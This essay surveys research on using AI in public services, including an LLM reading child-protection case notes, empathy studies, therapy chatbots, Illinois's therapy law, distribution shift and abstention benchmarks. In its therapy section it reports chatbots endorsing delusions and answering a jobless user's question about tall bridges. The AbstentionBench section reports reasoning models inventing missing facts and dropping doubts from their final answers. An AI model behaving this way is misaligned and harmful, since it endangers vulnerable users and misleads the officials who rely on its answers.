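Child protection agencies keep long written records, so researchers can test how much a machine can learn from the records alone. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian agency that suspected its caseworkers were staying involved with some families for too long. Each family there normally agrees with its caseworker on a service plan, which lists activities such as learning to control anger. The caseworker then writes notes on visits, calls and messages.

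The researchers had notes on 720 families, with an average of 73 notes each. For 100 of these families, they asked a language model whether each note showed progress on an activity in the plan. One researcher read all 6,031 of these families' notes and answered the same question, consulting colleagues at the agency about the difficult ones.

In cases that lasted less than five months, the model's classifications matched the researcher's on 80% of the notes. Their kappa score, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.60. In cases of roughly eight to thirteen months, kappa fell to 0.40. Most of the decline came from notes that the model marked as progress and the researcher didn't. The model wrongly marked 27% of the irrelevant notes as relevant in the short cases and 47% in the longer ones.

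Some of these mistakes had technical causes. The researchers used a small model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because they could run it on their own machines and keep the records private. They had also removed people's names, so the model often couldn't tell which parent had done something. It also didn't recognize that a hospital's initials and the words "Form 1" pointed to mental health care. A larger model with the names left in would probably avoid many of these errors.

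Other notes were hard for people as well. One plan said the agency would get two separated parents to work with a family mediator. The parents were in conflict, so the caseworker reluctantly took on the role and arranged the children's visits between them. Agency staff thought a manager might not count this as progress, since mediating wasn't part of the caseworker's job. But they also said caseworkers often do things outside their official duties to build rapport with a family, so the mediating could count.

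In the longest cases, the plan became outdated. For example, a plan might call for a parent to spend time with a child, and then a court might put that parent under house arrest. Caseworkers turned to the new problem before anyone had rewritten the plan, while the model still compared their notes with the old one.

This is only indirect evidence about relationships, because the researcher who labelled the notes hadn't met the families either. The researcher did have access to people with social work training. But every note existed because a caseworker had visited, phoned or listened to someone. A better model would understand the notes better, but it would still need somebody the mother was willing to talk to. Moon and colleagues think such models could be useful for showing caseworkers where a case has departed from its plan, and the practitioners who worked on the study agreed.

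### Being heard and accepting a decision

Researchers on procedural justice study whether people think an authority treated them fairly, separately from whether they got what they wanted. The psychologist Tom Tyler and others have repeatedly found that people accept unwelcome decisions from courts and police more readily if the authority let them give their side and treated them with respect.

People may want to be heard because they want to influence the result. Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990) by giving students a target for a piece of work. Some could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only after it was fixed, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure was the fairest, but those who commented too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who could not comment.

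Influence therefore can't be the whole explanation. People also seem to value being heard because it suggests that the authority takes them seriously. This makes their acceptance of a decision poor evidence that it was right. A benefits office could exploit the effect to make claimants more content with bad decisions, by letting them talk and then ignoring what they said.

If being heard matters as a sign of respect, its value may depend on who is listening. A chatbot could be available at two in the morning to take down a driver's account of losing her job without interrupting her, but she might still doubt that anybody had heard it.

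### The same words under different labels

Several experiments test whether people react differently to a message depending on whether they think a person or an AI system wrote it. Researchers show participants the same kind of text, but tell some that a person wrote it and others that an AI system did.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, asked participants to describe a difficult situation in their lives. Each received a reply written by either a person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, with a label, sometimes false, saying which had written it. The chatbot's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. According to Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out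 when the labels were true, and people felt equally heard by either. The human writers had no training in giving support, so the comparison doesn't show how the chatbot would do against a counsellor.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. AI wrote all the replies, which differed only in whether they were labelled as human or AI. People found the replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Their ratings fell if they suspected that the human writer had used AI. The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

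In the first of these studies, participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited a minute while another participant or an AI system supposedly wrote to them. Labeling the reply as human raised empathy ratings by 0.34 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the study with a newer model and 272 participants and found an effect of 0.47. The replication was a Stanford student's class project that had not been peer reviewed, and it gives two different sets of averages for the main comparison, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

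The results are similar in medicine. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, used 65 questions that patients had posted on a public forum, each with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. They asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient and to rate a single answer for empathy, from 1 to 5. The average ratings were:

| Actual author | Labelled as a physician's | Labelled as a chatbot's |
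|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physician | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The actual author made a difference of about one point, and the label made a difference of about a third of a point. Trained coders who didn't know who had written what found the physicians' answers much more hurried. Doctors who answer strangers on a forum may well write more warmly to their own patients.

A chatbot's answer with a physician's name on it received the highest rating in the table. A hospital that cared only about ratings would therefore have the chatbot write the answers and a doctor sign them. This would deceive patients about who had paid attention to them, which is a good reason not to decide by ratings alone. If a patient wants a doctor to know what happened to her, it isn't enough for her to believe that the doctor knows.

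Honest labels can also make people think less of the advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) found that people rated the same medical advice as less empathic and less reliable when it was labelled as written by AI, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation on each measure. Advice labelled "human + AI" was rated no better than advice labelled as AI's alone. Participants were also less willing to follow advice if they thought AI had been involved. A doctor who tells patients that a program helped draft her letter may therefore make them less willing to follow her advice, even though her relationship with them is supposed to have the opposite effect.

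#### Studies from 2026

More recent work makes the label effect look less dependable. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, collected ratings of advice written for a friend whose relationship might be ending. Half of the texts came from people and half from GPT-4, and the researchers had picked those that earlier readers thought most likely to be human. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. In the second, with 500 people, every page repeated the label next to an icon, and a human label raised ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of emotional empathy (how far the author seemed to share the friend's feelings) by 0.21. Readers rated GPT-4's advice higher for quality in both experiments, whatever the label.

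One reason for the weaker result may be that nearly a third of the people in the first experiment couldn't correctly recall what they had been told about the author. Another may be that they were judging advice to somebody else, and a person who has just described her own divorce may care more about whether a human read what she wrote.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies, each with 148 to 196 participants, in which people who wanted a caring reply could choose a human or an AI source, always truthfully labelled. They chose the human source in 57% to 62% of cases, but rated the AI replies they received higher. On a seven-point scale, the gap was more than 0.8 points when research assistants had written the human replies, and about 0.2 when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and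 other writers whom raters had judged highly empathic.

In the fourth study, participants described situations from their own lives and later received replies written for them. They still chose people more often but rated AI's replies about a quarter of a point higher. They rated only replies from a source they had picked, so some of the gap could reflect the situations for which they preferred AI.

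People may choose a human source because they expect better replies, in which case they would presumably switch once they learned otherwise. Or they may want a person's attention for its own sake and accept a clumsier message to get it, as people do when they call a friend who is bad at comforting them. These experiments can't separate the two explanations. They also gave people single messages from strangers, so they leave out most of what Pugh describes, including what people disclose only after several visits with the same person.

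### Chatbots as therapists

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half could use Therabot for four weeks, while the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression and 31% among those with anxiety, significantly more than on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with the chatbot about as highly as patients in other studies had rated their bond with a human therapist.

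Therabot's users knew they were talking to a machine, so a person can apparently form something like a working relationship with one. In PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy*, by contrast, readers of therapy transcripts gave the human ones much higher scores once they knew who had written them. Unlike Therabot's users, those readers were judging therapy that someone else had received.

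The Therabot trial does not show that the chatbot is as good as a therapist, because the control group received no treatment during the comparison period. Staff also monitored the conversations and contacted users when they saw a risk, so the trial tested a chatbot with human supervision, which is considerably more expensive than a chatbot alone.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) reports a trial that assigned 104 women with anxiety disorders, all living in war zones, either to daily use of a chatbot called Friend or to hour-long sessions with a human therapist three times a week. Anxiety fell by 30% to 35% with the chatbot and by 45% to 50% with the therapist, depending on the scale. But most health services offer far less therapy than this, and the chatbot might have done as well as, or better than, a therapist seen for an hour once a fortnight.

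Averages can also hide rare and serious failures. *Expressing Stigma and Inappropriate Responses Prevents LLMs from Safely Replacing Mental Health Providers* (Moore et al., 2025) compared the behaviour of language models and commercial therapy chatbots with professional guidelines. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Some went along with delusions instead of questioning them. When a user said that he had just lost his job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, some chatbots answered the question, although a therapist would have recognised a possible risk of suicide.

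These objections are about competence, and a newer system might pass the same tests. Moore and colleagues also argue that a therapeutic relationship needs someone with an identity and something at stake, and passing those tests wouldn't answer this argument. A therapist who says "I was worried about you last week" has spent part of her week worrying. Therabot's results are evidence against the claim that patients can't improve without such a relationship, but they don't rule out that patients lose something when it's missing.

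### Illinois's law on AI in therapy

Illinois restricted AI therapy in August 2025 with the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. Only a licensed professional may provide therapy in the state or advertise it to the public, so a company may not offer an AI system as a therapist. The Act also limits what licensed professionals may do with AI. They may not let it:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
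- communicate with clients therapeutically
- produce recommendations or a treatment plan that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved
- detect a client's emotions or mental state.

A therapist may use AI for administrative work such as appointments and billing, and for supporting work such as keeping records. If the software records or transcribes a session, she needs the client's written consent. She remains responsible for everything the AI produces. The Act doesn't cover religious counselling, peer support, or self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

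This is stricter than the human review requirements for credit or medical insurance. A professional may approve a treatment plan that a machine has drafted, but a therapeutic conversation between the machine and a client is unlawful even if a professional approves it. A clinic that copied the Therabot trial, with staff watching the conversations, would apparently break the law.

The Act's stated aim is to protect people from unqualified services, which is a concern about competence. If later trials showed that a supervised chatbot was safe and worked as well as weekly sessions with a therapist, that concern would no longer support a complete ban on therapeutic conversations with chatbots. Legislators who wanted to keep the ban would have to argue that patients still have a claim to a human therapist, and explain why the state should enforce that claim against patients who would rather waive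 it.

The law also probably doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots that nobody markets as therapy, even if someone in Illinois talks to one about her depression every night. The restriction therefore mostly affects products built for therapy, whose makers have more reason to run trials and employ clinicians.

### People with no human service to lose

Many people who might turn to a chatbot would otherwise be on a waiting list, like the control group in the Therabot trial, yet those who argue for keeping this work human often assume that a person is available to do it. Festor and colleagues cite surveys in which a third of people in the UK had used AI for emotional support, and 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI as a conversation partner. Wenger and colleagues suggest that AI could help where human support falls short, while still letting people choose a human.

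Pugh calls this the "better than nothing" argument, and she distrusts it. Governments and employers decide how many therapists and teachers to pay for, so the lack of a human alternative is partly their choice, and a cheap substitute makes that choice easier to defend. She expects a divided system in which rich people get human attention and poor people get machines. This prediction about budgets could be wrong, but it explains why the same chatbot can be good for someone who needs help tonight and bad for a town whose council uses it to justify not replacing its last counsellor.

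Some people would rather talk to a machine even when a person is available. In Wenger and colleagues' first and fourth studies, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time. Lucas and colleagues (2014), in *It's Only a Computer*, had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid of disclosing things and showed more sadness than those who believed a person controlled it.

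People may tell a machine things they would hide from a person, which reverses part of the argument from information. A patient who is ashamed of his drinking may tell a program how much he drinks but admit only half of it to his doctor. A mother may tell a chatbot that she is afraid of her partner but hide it from a caseworker who has the power to take her children away. Her openness would depend on believing that nobody was judging her, though, and that belief may be false if the agency runs the chatbot, because her caseworker could read the conversation. An agency that wanted to use a machine in this way would have to tell her first, and might then lose much of the candour it hoped for.

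## New and unusual cases that rules and data do not cover

People also defend human decisions on the ground that some cases are unlike earlier ones. This can mean three different things, and a parking office might meet all of them in the same week:

- **The authors of the rule did not foresee the case.** A delivery robot waits in a paid bay, and the by-law, which is older than such robots, requires a ticket for every "vehicle".
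- **The case is unlike the data a model learned from.** A program that predicts whether drivers will keep up instalments has learned from people with monthly wages. A fruit picker who earns her whole year's income in the summer then asks to pay in instalments.
- **The world has changed, so old patterns mislead.** Drivers with permanent jobs at the local factory have always paid, but the factory announced last week that it will close.

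A case can be new in one way and ordinary in another. A 104-year-old driver would be rare in any data set, but the by-law applies to her like everyone else. Gaps in data and gaps in rules also need different remedies. More data would improve predictions about fruit pickers, but data about where robots stop cannot show whether the council wants to charge them.

### Cases the rule's authors did not foresee

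In a 1958 lecture, quoted in Harvard's *legal theory*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. He said that a word like "vehicle" has a "core of settled meaning", which includes cars, and a "penumbra of debatable cases", such as roller skates and toy cars. He later called this feature of rules their open texture. Even a rule that works smoothly in ordinary cases will at some point meet a case where it is unclear whether it applies. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart points out that rules of interpretation can reduce this uncertainty but can't remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

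Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't solve this by writing longer rules. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aim is partly undecided. A council that bans vehicles has decided to keep cars out for peace and quiet. It hasn't decided whether quiet matters more than the pleasure children get from electric toy cars, because nobody thought about toy cars. Whoever deals with the first one has to choose between those interests, and the choice makes the council's aim more definite.

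An authority can avoid making such choices by picking a few features, such as wheels and a motor, and applying the rule to everything that has them. Hart called this formalism. It makes the law predictable, but he objected that it settles future cases "in the dark". The Dutch speeding law was an example, because it left no way to reduce a fine when a road sign was missing.

Some areas of life need fewer case-by-case decisions than others. A rule against killing works because very few circumstances change anyone's view of killing, and lawmakers can list most of them, such as self-defence. Negligence law instead requires "reasonable care", because even stopping at every junction is a bad precaution when a passenger is bleeding to death.

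In a famous debate with Hart, Lon Fuller argued that a rule's language could never settle a case by itself, as Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller imagined residents who want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but one has to ask what the park's ban on vehicles is for before deciding whether it applies. If Fuller was right, a program that only matches words to facts could go wrong even in a case that looks routine.

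*H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* offers another reading of Hart, in which his case for judicial discretion rests mainly on policy rather than on the nature of language. On that reading, a legislature could reasonably choose rigid rules where predictability matters most and accept some bad results. Such results seem tolerable for parking fines but much less so for benefits that people live on.

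Aristotle described a remedy for the same problem more than two thousand years earlier in *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that laws are written in general terms, so they give the wrong result in some cases even when the lawgiver made no mistake. Equity corrects the law in the particular case, as the lawgiver would have done if he had been there. Aristotle compares it to the lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the shape of each stone. He also calls people equitable if they take less than the law would give them. That description fits a council that waives a fine it could collect.

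Aristotle's and Hart's accounts lead to different conclusions about automation. On Aristotle's account, the task is to work out what the lawgiver would have said. That is a kind of prediction, and a language model with access to the council's debates might be good at it. On Hart's account, there may be nothing to predict, because the council never settled its aim. Somebody with the authority to make policy has to settle it, however sensible a model's proposal might be. This is a lasting reason to leave the decision to people, but a modest one, since the council could give a model that authority. To do so, it would at least need to know that it was delegating policy decisions as well as administrative work.

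### Inputs unlike the training data

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the cases it is later used on. Let *x* stand for the recorded facts about a driver and *y* for whether she pays. The model uses past examples to estimate P(*y* | *x*), the probability of payment given those facts. One kind of shift changes P(*x*), how often different facts occur, as when fruit pickers begin to apply. Another changes P(*y* | *x*), so the same facts now lead to different results, as when a permanent job at the factory stops being a sign of steady income.

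A small invented example shows how a model can be almost certain and still wrong. Suppose that monthly incomes in the training data ran from £800 to £3,000, and that drivers who earned more were more likely to pay. The model fits this formula:

log-odds of paying = 2 × (monthly income in thousands of pounds) − 3

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of paying divided by the chance of not paying. The formula gives these estimates:

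| Monthly income | Log-odds | Estimated chance of paying | Similar drivers in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | −1 | 27% | Many |
| £2,000 | 1 | 73% | Many |
| £3,000 | 3 | 95% | A few |
| £6,000 | 9 | 99.99% | None |

The driver with £6,000 is the fruit picker, who received most of her summer's pay in one month and will earn nothing until next year, so she may well miss her later instalments. The estimate is so high because the formula extends the pattern far beyond the last example. The percentage depends on how far her income lies from £1,500, where the estimate is 50%, not on how many similar drivers the model learned from. If the office referred cases to an official only when the model was less than 80% sure, nobody would look at her file.

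The office could also refer every income outside the range in the data. That would catch the fruit picker but not the factory worker, whose income, job and payment history all look normal. For that case, the office would have to compare its predictions with recent payments, which takes months, or employ someone who had heard the news about the factory.

Unusual combinations of traits are harder to detect than an unusual value for a single trait. Alkhatib and Bernstein point out in *Street–Level Algorithms* (2019) that each additional trait makes a combination rarer, so even ten times as much data might add only one more example. A widowed father who has a disability and has just immigrated may be unlike anyone in the records, even though they include many widowers, disabled people and immigrants.

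### Errors that never reach the records

Records don't show all of a model's mistakes. Suppose 1,000 drivers ask to pay their fines in instalments, and the model approves 800 and refuses 200, who must pay in full at once. Of the 800 it approves, 720 keep up their payments, so the model appears to be right 90% of the time. But suppose 120 of the refused drivers would also have kept up their payments. The model was then right about 720 of the drivers it approved and 80 of those it refused, or 80% of the total. The office can't calculate this figure, because it never gave the refused drivers a chance to pay in instalments.

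Retraining doesn't help if the outcomes are missing. If the model refuses every taxi driver, next year's data will contain no taxi drivers who paid in instalments, and the refusals will continue. Programs that predict whether defendants will return to court have the same gap, because they are trained on data about defendants whom judges released. A defendant who stayed in jail could not miss a hearing.

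An office can fill part of the gap by approving a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse and seeing what they do. This costs little when the decision is about instalments, but child protection agencies can't leave children in homes they believe to be dangerous to test a prediction. A loan officer deciding in place of the model would have the same gap, because she never finds out what happened to the people she turned away. But she may notice that she has never dealt with a taxi driver before and ask him how his income works.

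### Rethinking the rule before or after the decision

Alkhatib and Bernstein adapt Lipsky's term and use "street-level algorithms" for systems that make decisions directly about people. Their main argument is that an official who notices a new kind of case can use it to refine her understanding of the policy before she decides, while an algorithm applies the boundary it learned earlier. People can correct the algorithm only after the decision, and only if somebody reports the mistake.

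Their clearest example comes from Facebook, which drew protests in 2008 for removing pictures of mothers breastfeeding. The company changed its policy to allow them, and its moderators then had to decide whether a picture counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't feeding or the child was much older. They discussed what each answer would imply before deciding which pictures to allow. The program that later took over nudity detection simply removed several of these kinds of picture.

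YouTube's system for deciding which videos may carry advertisements made a similar mistake when it classified videos by transgender people as sexually explicit. When some creators removed the word "transgender" from their titles and changed nothing else, their videos earned money normally. Alkhatib and Bernstein attribute the mistake to changes in public discussion of gender that the system's older data did not reflect. A system at this scale can make hundreds of thousands of decisions before anyone retrains it.

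A correct answer can also look like a mistake because it is unusual. Programs that check the quality of online piecework often compare each worker's answer with those of other workers. A worker who gives an unusual but correct answer may therefore lose her pay, although a supervisor who read it could have seen that it was good.

The comparison is somewhat generous to people, because a busy official may not rethink a rule even when able to. Facebook's moderation team had time to debate its policy, but a moderator with a long queue of pictures doesn't. Lack of time also led Lipsky's officials to fall back on routines, and Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledge that many officials have discriminated.

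Technology has also shortened the delay. A company that uses a language model can add a sentence to its instructions, such as "allow breastfeeding pictures even if the child is not feeding", and the change takes effect without retraining. Somebody still has to discover the problem first. Alkhatib and Bernstein acknowledged that their argument assumed systems that need feedback or more training to change and that often mislabel new cases with high confidence. They thought a system could take over an official's role only if it showed that it could reflect on how unusual a case was before deciding it.

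Until then, they recommend improving appeals, partly by showing people the earlier cases that the system treated as most similar to theirs, with personal details removed. The fruit picker might see that the program had grouped her with well-paid office workers, and could then explain the difference. They also suggest that an appeal shouldn't go back to the same model or staff, who might repeat the mistake.

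### The broken leg

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known argument for departing from a formula. Suppose a formula correctly gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that he broke his leg that morning should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they were too rare.

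Gordon Allport, another psychologist, had made a more sweeping objection in the 1940s. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular boy among them has an 80% chance of reoffending, because his circumstances might make it almost certain or almost impossible. But a court that knows nothing else about him will still make fewer mistakes over many cases if it relies on the 80% figure, and to do better it needs to know something specific about him.

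Meehl's example meets that requirement unusually well because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. He warned that people treat far too many cases as exceptions because of weak evidence or a feeling about the person.

Suppose a formula is right in about 80% of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and 20 of the files contain a real broken leg that makes the formula wrong. An official finds and corrects all 20, but she also overrides the formula in 100 other cases that merely strike her as unusual. The formula was right in about 80 of those, so her 120 overrides produce about 40 correct decisions and 80 wrong ones. Even if she catches every real broken leg, she does more harm than good once she makes more than about 33 of these extra overrides. How well officials choose their exceptions in practice has to be measured.

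An office could ask officials to write down the fact that justifies each exception and how it changes the likely outcome. The office would accept "Her payslips show no income until June" but not "She seems unreliable." If the same exception recurs, the office can add a question about it to the form so the model can learn from the answers.

Meehl's warning applies most directly to predictions, because later events can show whether an exception was justified, whereas no later event can show whether the toy car belonged in the park. Hart, though, saw a related danger in courts treating too many questions as permanently open and paying too little attention to the limits that a statute's wording does set.

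### Tests in unfamiliar environments

Many of these arguments date from a time when no program could cope with a situation its designers hadn't prepared it for. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can do this. The system has to find out how a game works by acting, build a model that predicts what will happen, identify the goal from occasional rewards, and change its plan as new information appears.

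When the ARC Prize Foundation released its ARC-AGI-3 test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test's games. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

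The set-up matters a great deal. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its earlier reasoning. An agency that buys a model might therefore find that it handles unfamiliar cases much better or worse than its published score suggests.

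Even the lower September figure undermines the strict version of Alkhatib and Bernstein's claim. Astra revises its approach during a game, without retraining. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Astra needed an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than human players. Anyone who wants people to decide unusual cases can no longer rely on the general claim that machines only repeat patterns they have seen.

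The games still leave out much of what makes a legal or welfare case difficult. ARC Prize's organisers say that closed, deterministic puzzles, in which the same move always has the same effect, don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. A player can also try a move to see what happens, but a benefits office can't refuse a family's rent support as an experiment and reverse the decision once they have lost their home. The puzzles also don't involve people who might conceal their income or be afraid of their partner.

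A game also has a goal, even if the player has to discover it. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports that public services often define their outcomes poorly and inconsistently. The researchers spent eight months studying an American child welfare agency that served about 900 families. They note that a person's situation can stabilise and destabilise several times, which makes a successful outcome hard to define. If a mother finds a flat, loses it and finds another, the agency can't tell from its records whether its help worked.

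In Hart's terms, ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system deals with ignorance of fact, but not how it deals with an undecided aim. A system that scored 100% would have shown that it could find out what counts as winning, but an official who handles the first toy car has to help decide what the aim is.

### Recognising a question that has no answer

Even a very capable system may receive a file with too little information for a decision. To handle routine cases alone, it must stop and ask about such a file or refer it to a person, which researchers call abstention.

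*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 data sets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. Other questions contained a false assumption, depended on personal opinion, had no known answer, or concerned events after the model's training. The researchers also deleted the background information from ordinary mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

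The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. The researchers counted "I don't know", expressions of uncertainty and mentions of missing information as abstention. Recall was nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer, but close to zero on one medical data set. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Another language model marked the responses and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample, so small differences between models may reflect marking errors.

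Extra training in reasoning made the problem worse. Two models with this training abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, even in mathematics and science, where the training was supposed to help. They often invented the missing information. Sometimes their written reasoning included doubts that the final answer left out, so an official who saw only the answer would have no reason to look again. Letting the models reason longer generally made them abstain even less, although careful instructions helped.

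*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) offers a more hopeful explanation, finding that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not. If so, developers may only need to train models to act on information they already have, which would be much easier than giving them an ability they lack. The study also proposes a method that improves abstention.

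*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its figures can't show how a system from late 2026 would behave. Evidence about newer systems is thinner. Live Science quotes the head of applied research at Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers, as saying that in early testing GPT-6 Astra "surfaces unsupported assumptions" and turns gaps into drafting positions. The quotation comes from OpenAI's announcement and gives no error rates. A public office also needs more than a system that finds gaps. A lawyer may want a draft that works around a missing document, while a benefits office may need the program to stop until someone has found it.

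An agency can adapt the method to its own files without waiting for better published evidence. It could take 200 closed cases, remove from each a fact that the decision depended on, and count how often the system decides anyway. It should also mix in complete files, since a system that referred everything to an official would get a perfect score on the first 200. This would test how the system handles missing facts, but not how it handles a change such as a factory closing, which alters what a complete file means. To test that, the agency would need files from after the change, and by then some decisions would already have gone wrong.

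## Which decisions the public wants people to make

Surveys can show which decisions people want to leave to a person, but not whether that preference is right. If most patients want a doctor to read their scans, a hospital has a reason to offer them one, but a program may still miss fewer cancers. Public preference deserves some weight because public offices act on citizens' behalf and need their cooperation. It deserves less when the harm falls on someone else, for example if voters prefer human officials who wrongly refuse more disability claims than a program would.

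The psychologists Bigman and Gray ran nine studies for an influential early paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018). They found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. This dislike was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. It was hard to remove, though limiting the machine to giving advice reduced it somewhat.

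People seem to mind AI less when it checks compliance with a moral standard somebody has already set than when it makes the moral decision itself. The difference is similar to that between issuing a parking fine and deciding whether to waive it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), researchers asked 302 people about AI in one of these two roles. The average preference score for AI was 46.9 for checking and 34.5 for deciding, though answers varied widely in both groups. When asked to explain their views, 35% of the checking group and 18% of the deciding group mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives. Others said that moral decisions need people because such decisions are emotional, subjective and complex.

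### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, proposed four factors that might explain which tasks people are willing to delegate:

- **Motivation** is how much a person enjoys the task, wants to master it or thinks it valuable.
- **Difficulty** covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skills a task requires, and confidence that a person can do it.
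- **Risk** covers the chance of failure, the harm it would do and whether someone would have to answer for it.
- **Trust** covers belief in the machine's ability, belief that it shares one's values and the need to understand its reasons.

They collected 1,000 responses from Americans on 100 tasks. Each person rated one task on these factors and chose whether to do it without AI, lead with AI's help, let AI lead with a person's help, or automate it fully. Half of the responses were about tasks the person would do herself, and half were about tasks she would ask someone else to do.

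None of the 100 tasks had an average rating closest to full automation. People most often chose to have a person lead and AI assist. Willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with belief in the machine's ability (0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for other people's). People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills (about −0.3). No measure of risk or motivation, including whether someone should be held accountable for mistakes, correlated significantly with willingness to delegate after correction for the number of tests.

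Responses to individual tasks suggest that motivation sometimes affects what people will delegate. People were much less willing to delegate reading a bedtime story to their child than scheduling an important business meeting, even though they thought reading the story was less risky. These comparisons are rough because each task had only about five responses in each version.

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a more recent survey, also found that trust strongly predicts how much automation people want. A one-point increase in trust was associated with a 0.47-point increase in preferred automation on a five-point scale. People wanted the least automation in mental health and emotional support, although 10% of responses there favoured complete automation, about the same share as in medicine.

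If trust in a machine's ability explains most of the reluctance to let it decide, the public's objections are mainly about competence. But someone who dislikes the idea of an AI judge may also say it would judge badly, so a correlation between distrust and reluctance can't show which came first.

### Objections that better performance would remove

In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) asked Americans whether they supported automating 940 occupations, and varied what they were told about the AI. Respondents supported automating about 30% of the occupations given AI's current abilities, and about 58% if AI outperformed people at lower cost. About 12%, including caregiving, therapy and spiritual leadership, remained off limits because people found automating them morally repugnant.

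This is close to the test for a standing reason, and the objections to automating many occupations apparently failed it. The objections that remained could be standing reasons, but some respondents may not have believed that a machine could be a better therapist.

Agreement with a strongly worded principle is weaker evidence of what the public wants. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a nine-country survey of attitudes to military AI, measured principled opposition with three statements, one of which was that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone might agree with that statement but change their mind if a machine would kill fewer civilians. The researchers acknowledge that testing this would require questions that vary the expected harm.

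In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people about possible uses of AI. Of these participants, 100 considered systems that would do people's jobs, and the rest considered personal health uses, such as planning meals. For each use, participants said whether someone should develop it, why, and what would change their minds.

On average, about 84% of participants supported developing the personal uses of AI, and 59% supported developing the professional ones. Support was about 83% for an AI computer support specialist, 52% for an AI lawyer and 38% for an AI primary school teacher. Most reasons concerned costs and benefits, but 30% of the answers about the teacher and 22% of those about the lawyer were based on a rule or on the value of the act itself. One participant wrote that "a human touch is 100% necessary" in teaching.

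Some of the reasons participants gave could stop applying. Some participants thought children needed contact with people, while others thought AI would lack empathy. The objection about empathy might disappear if pupils felt well understood by AI.

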